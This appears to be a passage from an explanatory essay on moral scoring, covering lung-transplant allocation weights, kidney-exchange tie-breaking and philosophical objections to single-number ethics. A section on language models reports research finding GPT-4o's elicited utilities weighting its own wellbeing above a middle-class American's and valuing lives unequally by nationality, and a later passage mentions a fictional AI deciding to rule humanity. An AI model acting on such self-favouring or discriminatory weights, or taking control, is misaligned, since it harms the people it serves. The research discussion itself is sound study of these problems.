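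This change puts Sam ahead of Nora, who would have led 37.1 to 33.0 under the old rules. She would still lead by 2.6 points if the board had changed only the weights, and by 1.1 if it had changed only the distance scale. Someone who read only the list of weights would therefore miss most of the reason she lost her place.

Patients and doctors objected strongly. The directors of a lung programme in Tampa argued that hospitals can already filter out distant offers, so there was no need to penalise patients whose hospitals are willing to travel. They also pointed out that the score already disadvantages older patients with scarred lungs, whose predicted survival after a transplant is shorter. Sinha wanted the board to reverse the change, or else to take all five points from children's priority. He also thinks one of the main problems is that doctors refer patients too late, which the score can't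 fix because it ranks only people already on the list.

The change took effect in May 2026 and expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. Public comments were due by July 3, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group that campaigned against the change. OPTN's (2026) agenda for the August board meeting listed no vote on the weights.

### Other organs

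Lungs appear to be the only organ that the United States allocated this way as of late 2026. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes its committees' work on a similar score for kidneys and pancreases, which had been under way since at least 2021. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told OPTN to pause this kind of work until it had dealt with the problem of patients being skipped.

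Heart patients are still sorted into six levels of urgency. In October 2026, Lyden and colleagues proposed replacing the levels with a score based on five laboratory results and four devices that support the heart. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that the score was better at identifying who would die without a transplant. Patients at the top of the list had a six-week death rate of 15.7% under the score and 11.2% under the levels, so the score put sicker people first. It measures only urgency, while the lung score weighs urgency against other goals.

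### Kidney exchange

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but has the wrong blood type. If two such pairs are compatible with each other, each donor can give to the other pair's patient. Larger exchanges work the same way, and a computer searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets produce the same maximum number, so the program needs a way to choose among them.

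Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's moral judgments to break these ties. They first asked online workers which facts about patients should count. From the answers they chose three features with two levels each: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and other illness (none, or skin cancer in remission). These features combine to make eight possible patients. In a second survey, 289 workers saw pairs of these patients and chose which one should get a kidney.

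The researchers then gave each patient a score s using the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(choosing i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

| | 30 years old | 70 years old |
|---|---|---|
| Light drinker, no other illness | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Light drinker, past cancer | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Heavy drinker, no other illness | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Heavy drinker, past cancer | 0.036 | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that people will choose the healthy young light drinker over the healthy old one 93% of the time (1/1.07). Being 70 divides the score by roughly 9 to 14 in every row, so the features' effects nearly multiply, and an additive model would fit the logarithms of the scores fairly well.

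In simulated exchanges, patients with high scores got kidneys more often when the program used the scores, and patients with low scores got them less often. The total number of transplants didn't fall, because the program used the scores only to choose among sets of swaps that tied for the most transplants.

The exact scores mattered little as long as their order stayed the same. Suppose one pair can swap with either of two others, whose patients score 0.103 and 0.070. Both swaps produce two transplants, so the program picks the one with the higher-scoring patient. It would make the same choice if that patient scored 0.9. This is reassuring for anyone who doubts that a survey can measure how much more one patient should count than another, but it depends on using the scores only to break ties. If a program could give up a transplant to get a higher total score, the sizes of the scores would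 matter a great deal.

The study was a demonstration, and its weights are a poor guide for a real exchange. The workers were not a representative sample of the public, and a 50-year-old who has two drinks a week has no score. We also can't tell whether the workers marked down heavy drinkers because they expected the new kidney to fail or because they blamed the drinkers for being ill. A doctor could check the first reason against medical records. Apart from its separate priority for children, the lung score handles age in roughly that way, by using it to predict survival.

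People's answers also change. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked participants the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks about who should get a kidney. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. Averaging over many people removes some of this noise but hides real disagreement. If 60% of people think drinking should count against a patient and 40% think the hospital should ignore it, the average is a moderate penalty that few of them may support.

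### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Language models can have something like moral weights that nobody chose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers, a method Ren and colleagues later applied to functional wellbeing. A single set of utilities explained the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

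To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome, such as how many people from a given country recover from a terminal illness. They then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 0.5 for two countries, while b is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. In the model, saving one person from the first country is then worth 1, the same as saving about 7.4 people from the second (0.5 ln 7.4 ≈ 1).

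By this method, one life in Japan had about the same weight for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as ten in the United States. Lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India had even more weight. The model's own wellbeing also seemed to have more weight than that of a middle-class American.

However, the calculation magnifies small differences in b. If the gap between the two values were 0.5 instead of 1, the exchange rate would fall from 7.4 to 2.7. The logarithm also implies that saving two lives instead of one adds as much value as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000, which hardly anyone would accept as a moral principle. The curve may describe the model's choices well enough and still predict poorly what the model would do in a real emergency.

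The wording of the question also affects the results. Mazeika and colleagues made the model pick one of two outcomes. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o say that it had no preference, the apparent ranking of nationalities largely disappeared (*Randomness, Not Representation*). A forced choice can turn a very slight leaning into a consistent ranking, much as a person who thinks two strangers matter equally might always name the same one if they had to answer. The leaning could still do harm in a program that has to choose between people.

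The rates also differ between models. In October 2025, a blogger called Arctotherium repeated the measurements on newer systems and found large gaps by race and sex in most of them, but Grok 4 Fast treated everyone almost equally. A hospital that switched AI suppliers could therefore change its implicit weights without knowing it.

### Why the lung score is easier to defend

All three sets of weights come at least partly from choices between two options. The lung score is more defensible mostly because of how people use it.

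OPTN uses Nora's score of 34.54 only to decide who should get the first offer of one organ, not whether she should get pain relief or be allowed to vote. Kidney exchange scores have nearly as narrow a use, but researchers can ask a language model to compare almost anything, including lives, money and the model's own survival.

The inputs are also easier to agree on. They include blood tests, the distance a patient can walk in six minutes and the distance between two hospitals. The designers avoided the hardest problems with E and C by leaving out any measure of happiness or freedom. Unlike a QALY, the lung score also counts expected days of life without adjusting them for quality. The designers could leave out E and C because everyone on the list needs lungs to survive, but a program that had to choose between lung transplants and mental health care would have to include them.

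Because the formulas are public, Nora's doctor can work out exactly why she came second. If the formula misses something about her illness, her hospital can ask a review board for an exception. Patients can also campaign to change the weights, as they did in 2026. Freedman and colleagues published their weights too, but a working exchange would need a way for a patient to challenge them. Someone who loses out because of a language model's leanings may never learn about them, and the developer can't correct them by editing a table.

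Public rules and a right of appeal don't guarantee good weights. The board changed the lung score openly and by a large majority, but against the advice of the doctors who knew most about it. Still, the objectors could see which numbers had changed and ask for the old ones back.

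## Does a single score leave out too much of morality?

Most people who objected to the new lung weights wanted better weights. Other critics think no weights would be good enough, because a single number oversimplifies morality. That complaint covers several different problems. Some options may be impossible to rank, and benefits may not be able to outweigh a right. A feature that is good in one situation may be bad in another. The score may omit things that matter, or change what its users care about. Solving one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

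### Choices that no scale can rank

The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly better legal career, with a nicer office, would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual test is whether a small improvement to one option would settle the choice.

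Giving each career a single score can't represent such a pair of careers. If both score 6.6, adding 0.1 to the legal career's score ranks it higher, and if the scores differ, one career already ranks higher. Replacing the sum with a geometric mean doesn't help, since any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

Some philosophers try to explain these cases away. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, as "bald" is. If so, learning more about the careers may not settle which is better, just as counting the hairs of a man who is borderline bald doesn't settle whether he is bald.

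The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks instead that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, which she calls being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that we can still compare them, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so if we can compare Mozart with the last sculptor, we can compare him with each earlier one, including Michelangelo. That step is open to doubt because it resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, though removing enough grains does.

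The explanation affects what a program should do. If we only lack information, it should look for more. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang allows a coin toss when we are uncertain or the options are incomparable, but says that options on a par never themselves justify one. She thinks a person should commit to one option, which creates a new reason to stick with it. She therefore wants machines to recognise these choices and involve people. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values, and acting on that distortion on a large scale produces misaligned AI.

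Her rule about coins seems too strict for small choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Tossing a coin seems fine there, but it would be disturbing in the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother.

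Wang suggests giving a program several sets of weights that all seem reasonable, and letting it rank one option above another only if every set agrees. Suppose the weights for body, experience and choice could reasonably be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, or anything in between:

| Career, with scores for body, experience and choice | V with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | V with weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
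|---|---|---|
| Clarinettist (6, 8, 4) | 6.60 | 6.20 |
| Lawyer (6, 5, 9) | 6.10 | 6.50 |
| Slightly happier lawyer (6, 5.2, 9) | 6.20 | 6.58 |
| Much happier lawyer (6, 7, 9) | 7.10 | 7.30 |

The two sets give different rankings of the clarinettist and the lawyer, even when the lawyer is slightly happier, so the program reproduces Raz's judgments. Both sets rank the much happier lawyer first. Checking only the two extreme sets is enough because V changes in a straight line between them.

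A cruder method discards an option only if another is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Wang objects that this leaves far too much undecided. Given a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, the method would keep both options, because only the second includes cake.

Ranges of weights also solve a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide your career. Under the first plan, you become a lawyer if the coin lands heads and a clarinettist if it lands tails. The second plan swaps the two careers and makes you slightly less happy in each. Neither plan gives a better result than the other, however the coin lands. But the first plan has a higher expected V under every set of weights, so the program picks it, as Hare thinks it should.

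Using a range of weights has two drawbacks. First, the edges of the range are as arbitrary as a single weight. In this example, raising the lawyer's experience score by 0.99 leaves the choice undecided, and raising it by 1.01 settles it. Second, the program needs a rule for undecided cases. Amartya Sen's rule permits any option that isn't worse than another, but someone who follows it could swap the slightly happier legal career for music, then swap music for the original legal career. Each swap is permissible, but together they leave the person worse off under every set of weights. The philosopher John Broome answers that choosing music over the better legal career also means choosing it over worse ones. A program could apply this by recording the options it turns down and refusing anything worse than one of them.

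It could also pass undecided cases to a person, which is practical for hospital policy but not for a car in traffic. Wang doubts that current AI agents could resolve a hard choice by deliberating rather than picking arbitrarily, because deliberating would require them to revise their own objectives.

### When a patient refuses treatment

Suppose Hana, a competent adult, refuses to let a surgeon amputate her infected foot, though the operation would probably give her many more years of good health. In the additive model, operating against her will lowers her score for choice and raises the other two, so surgery will always score higher overall if the benefit is large enough. But her refusal seems to make it wrong for the surgeon to operate, however much she would gain. If she changes her mind, the operation becomes acceptable, although nothing about her foot has changed.

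Rescaling the MedEthEx scores to give such refusals 13 points protected them only until somebody added a more serious harm. A safer design first applies side constraints, removing every option that breaks one, such as operating on a competent adult without consent. The program then picks the remaining option with the highest V. Robert Nozick, who introduced the term "side constraint", stressed that it differs from the goal of minimizing violations. Someone with that goal would violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations by others, which a side constraint forbids. Defenders of side constraints often appeal to the separateness of persons.

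Constraints are easy to program for clear cases but hard for risky ones. A constraint that forbids any chance of killing a bystander would forbid sending out an ambulance, since it might hit someone. If the constraint permits chances of up to one in a million, a program that makes ten million such decisions a year could kill ten people without breaking it. There may also be situations where every option breaks some constraint, so the program has no permitted choice.

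The philosophers David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum have a more flexible theory with two basic values, well-being and respect for beings that have rights. Neither value always takes priority. A quarantine can override someone's freedom of movement to protect the public, but no amount of useful knowledge would justify a medical experiment that exposes young children to a high risk of death without any benefit to them. Adults may weigh benefits against harms when deciding whether to give a young child an injection the child refuses, but not when a competent adult refuses one. The theory therefore allows a calculation like the additive model's, but only in some cases.

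A programmer could try to represent each right as a large fixed penalty for violating it, which would allow a quarantine when it prevents enough illness. But whether a violation is justified also depends on who benefits. Protecting other people can justify restricting someone's movements, whereas benefiting Hana doesn't justify operating on her. A plain total of everyone's V loses this information. The theory also provides no numbers for the penalties. DeGrazia and Millum settle conflicts by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, and careful people could make different adjustments.

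### Turning duties into values

Some philosophers would keep the rule "pick the best outcome" and change what makes an outcome good. This is called consequentialising, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes how to do it. We first count an act as part of its own outcome, so the outcome of breaking a promise includes the broken promise. We then rank outcomes that contain wrong acts below outcomes that don't. If we rank the outcome containing Hana's unwanted operation low enough, the program won't choose it.

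In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep it. Suppose a broken promise costs 10 points:

| | Abe keeps his promise, and Bert and Carl break theirs | Abe breaks his promise, and Bert and Carl keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Every broken promise costs 10 | −20 | **−10** |
| Abe's own broken promise costs 25 | **−20** | −25 |

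Breaking the promise comes out better in the first row. To get the usual verdict, that Abe should keep his promise, we have to count breaking it as worse, but only in Abe's ranking. Bert needs a ranking in which breaking Bert's promise is worse, and a bystander needs the first row, so the events no longer have one value that everybody should use.

The values may also have to vary over time. If Abe shouldn't break a promise today even to stop himself from breaking two next year, breaking today's promise must count as worse than breaking both of next year's, and next year the values must change. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, adds that an absolute ban on lying would require giving one's own present lie infinite negative value. A one-in-a-billion chance of lying would then have the same expected value as a certain lie, minus infinity, so the program would rank the two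 equally.

Morality also seems to give people options, which a single ranking can't represent. Suppose you have a severe headache, your neighbour has a mild one, and you have one aspirin. If the aspirin would do you 6 points of good and your neighbour 2, a plain sum requires you to take it yourself, but giving it away seems permissible too. One solution ranks acts twice, by the good they do overall and by the good they do to other people, and counts an act as wrong only if some alternative beats it on both rankings. Taking the aspirin does more good overall (6 points against 2), while giving it away does more good to other people (2 against 0), so both are permissible. The program now needs two numbers for each act, however.

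Dilemmas in which every option is wrong are harder to represent with a single score. In any short list of options, at least one has the highest score, so at least one always counts as permissible. Some philosophers suggest a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but no assignment of numbers can produce one.

Even when the verdicts match, the reasons for them may differ. Suppose gangsters will murder five strangers unless you murder a sixth. The obvious reason to refuse is what you owe the sixth person. But if you refuse because you rank the outcome in which you commit murder as worse, you seem to be acting on a wish to avoid doing wrong yourself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that respect for the victim can explain why you should rank the outcomes this way. Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that consequentialism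 is appealing because it judges acts by their outcomes and so treats killing and letting die alike, and that we lose that appeal if we rank killing as worse.

A programmer may not mind that, because a ranking with numbers makes it possible to calculate with uncertain duties. If the program deducts 1,000 points for operating without consent and there is a 2% chance that a consent form is invalid, the expected loss is 20 points, which the program can compare with the loss from delaying the operation to check the form. But the explanation still matters in new cases. A table that deducts 1,000 points for violating a refusal doesn't specify whether a letter Hana wrote ten years ago counts as a refusal.

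### Features that change sides

The additive model gives pleasure a positive weight wherever it occurs. Jonathan Dancy denies that any feature has to work this way. In one of his examples, a boy squashes worms for fun in the rain. The boy's enjoyment would normally be a reason to let him keep playing, but here it seems to make things worse. If his experience score rises by 2 and the weight is 0.5, the model adds 1 point, while Dancy would subtract something.

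The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains that W. D. Ross didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what we should do overall. But he did accept principles about what counts for or against an act, such as that having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it. Particularists such as Dancy go further than Ross and doubt even those principles.

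An interaction term can deal with the worms. We could replace 0.5 × E with

0.5 × E × (1 − 2K)

where K is 1 if the pleasure comes from another creature's suffering and 0 otherwise. The boy's 2 points of pleasure now count as −1. But football fans often enjoy the misery of their rivals, which seems harmless, so the exception needs an exception. With 20 yes-or-no facts about the situation, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and pleasure could in principle count differently in each.

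There may be far fewer real exceptions. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples aren't ultimate. "He will enjoy it" might be short for "he will enjoy it harmlessly", which could always count in favour of an act. Crisp also finds it hard to believe that causing an animal to suffer ever fails to count against an act. A hedonist could go further and insist that the boy's pleasure is good even here, and that the game is bad because of any suffering it causes the worms and the danger that he will grow crueller.

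Dancy can accept that two situations alike in every respect must get the same verdict. In that sense, a complete function from situations to verdicts exists. But if moral rules have endless exceptions, a description of that function may be no shorter than a list of every possible situation with its verdict, and nobody could write it down.

John McDowell reaches a similar conclusion by considering what a kind person knows. She can tell when a grieving friend wants company and when he wants to be alone, though she may not be able to state a rule that covers both. McDowell thinks any such rule, applied mechanically, would eventually give an answer we could see was wrong. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a teaching handout, sets out his argument about hard cases. In these cases we often run out of arguments and end up telling the other person, "You just don't see it." If moral knowledge consisted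 of principles, a clever enough person could always work out the answer from them. McDowell takes this as a reason to stop thinking of moral reasoning as deduction.

One could instead conclude that nobody has found the right principles yet, or that hard cases have no right answer. McDowell also uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about rules. A pupil who has learned to add 2 might continue the series after 1,000 with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that this is the same rule. The instruction alone can't force the usual reading, so we rely on a shared sense of how to continue. But this applies to arithmetic as much as to kindness, and calculators still add correctly. The argument shows that somebody has to judge whether a machine is applying a rule properly, but it doesn't show that machines can't apply moral rules.

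Machines can also learn from cases without anyone stating the rule. METHAD had only 69 medical cases, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing. If a language model could comfort grieving people as well as a kind person does, in situations unlike those it learned from, then a computer could produce the answers even if McDowell is right that nobody can write the rule.

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan sees problems with every approach to programming ethical AI, and illustrates two of them with the film *I, Robot*. A robot that follows a strict rule saves a detective instead of a child because his chance of survival is slightly higher. A computer with more freedom to interpret its rules decides that protecting humanity means ruling it. Arvan also thinks a machine that learns from human behaviour is likely to copy human wrongdoing. The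 paper suggests that AI systems should imagine different possible futures and renegotiate the meaning of moral terms with people, as Arvan thinks humans already do.

A film can't show how real machines will behave, but the worry about learning applies to real data too. The workers in the kidney survey may have rated heavy drinkers lower because they blamed them for drinking. Learned judgments are also harder to inspect than a published formula like the lung score.

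### Promises, desert, love and integrity

Suppose you promised to visit Omar in hospital this afternoon. Lena, in the next ward, would enjoy a visit just as much, and Omar has forgotten your promise. The additive model scores the two visits equally, because it counts only how people are doing, and your promise is a fact about the past. Most people would say you should visit Omar, even if Lena would enjoy it slightly more.

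Desert, or what people deserve for what they have done, also depends on the past. A drunk driver and the cyclist he hit may have identical injuries and identical scores. Some people would treat the cyclist first. Others think doctors should ignore blame, but even they would usually want a court to consider it, so the right weight for desert may depend on who is using the formula.

The obvious reply is to add more features, which is worth doing because a program that maximises an incomplete score may sacrifice whatever is missing. But the formula soon becomes complicated. Three features need three weights, plus three more numbers if each pair can interact. Adding promises, desert, love and integrity makes seven features, which need seven weights and 21 numbers for the pairs. Each new feature also needs a scale, and there is no questionnaire for measuring desert. The risk of double counting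 grows too, because a broken promise often makes someone unhappy and so could lower the score under both promises and subjective experience.

Love may be impossible to score. Raz imagined someone offering you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting. If we gave love a score and a weight, accepting would score higher than refusing once the sum was large enough. Raz argues that you can't be a companion unless you refuse to compare companionship with money. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, since that would make everyone who chose the money irrational.

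Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Sailors also spend months away from their families for wages, and nobody concludes that the sailors don't love their families. Raz can answer that accepting a job that involves absence is different from selling the absence itself. He seems right about what the choice means to the couple, but a program that gives career advice would still have to compare a higher salary with time at home.

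Bernard Williams's objection about integrity is harder to answer by adding another feature to the score. His example is George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who strongly opposes chemical weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research much more enthusiastically. Adding up the consequences favours taking the job, because George's family gets an income and the research goes more slowly.

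Williams would think that giving George's integrity 5 points in the calculation misses the problem. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments his life is built around. Scoring it treats it as one more input, which he must set aside whenever other people's plans make the total favor acting against it. Williams also thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to stop others from doing.

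People whom the weapons would kill might reasonably ask why they should die for George's commitments. Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other famous example, Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and Williams thought he probably should. A utilitarian can add that George needn't calculate, because the formula only defines which act is right and people often do better by following their commitments. That reply is less helpful for a program meant to calculate and recommend an action.

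### When the score replaces the value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and starts to be guided by that instead. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring mainly about steps. Nguyen also draws on Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on American law schools. Before magazines ranked the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of legal education they wanted, but afterwards many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

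This differs from the danger of maximising a score that leaves something out. The care home's manager could correct such a score, but only while she still cared about loneliness. After years of trying to raise V, she may come to think that a home with a high V is simply a good home, and then nobody will ask for the correction. A better formula would only partly help, because people could still stop thinking about what it was for.

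Defenders of scores can reply that people make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. Wang describes how a self-driving car typically chooses its path by adding up weighted terms for factors such as safety, comfort and progress. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to share risk, but the car's choices still distribute it. Hospital managers make a similar trade-off when they fund one ward instead of another.

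Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, proposes inferring the weights from such decisions. Suppose a hospital picks a project that raises B by 2 over one that raises E by 1. If its managers are maximising a weighted sum, 2wB must be at least as large as wE. If they later choose to raise E by 3 instead of B by 4, 3wE must be at least as large as 4wB. Together, these choices imply that wE is between 1.33 and 2 times wB, an explicit range that people can challenge.

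The method assumes that the decisions are based on a weighted sum, which the other objections deny. Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only by deliberating about a hard choice. The method would treat all three cases alike. If a surgeon always respects patients' refusals, it would also assign an enormous weight to choice, even though the surgeon may not be weighing anything.

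Still, the reply is strong where somebody has to ration something. Patients can't campaign against a doctor's unstated preferences as they did against the lung weights. But campaigners need their own idea of a fair system to compare the weights with, and value capture would gradually take that idea away.

### Sums, numbers and formulas

Simply adding up the three features fails for both Hana's refusal and the boy's enjoyment. Her refusal cancels benefits that would otherwise count, and his pleasure counts as a negative because of where it comes from. A more complex formula can handle both cases. Omar's forgotten promise shows only that physical well-being, subjective experience and capacity for choice aren't enough to compute moral value.

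A single number can't rank incommensurable options, unless they only seem incommensurable because we don't know which is better or because "better" is vague. The aspirin case also requires more than one number, and Abe's promise shows that we can't give each outcome a single value that holds for everyone. These cases still allow formulas that produce several totals, a separate ranking for each person, or a list of acceptable options.

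Only the view that moral knowledge can't be codified would rule out every formula, and the arguments for it show at most that people can't write a complete one. A program might still learn moral judgments from cases. Bernard Williams's and Nguyen's objections would apply even to a formula that always gave the right answer. George could accept the arithmetic and still object to living by it, and even an excellent score could replace the manager's own sense of good care.
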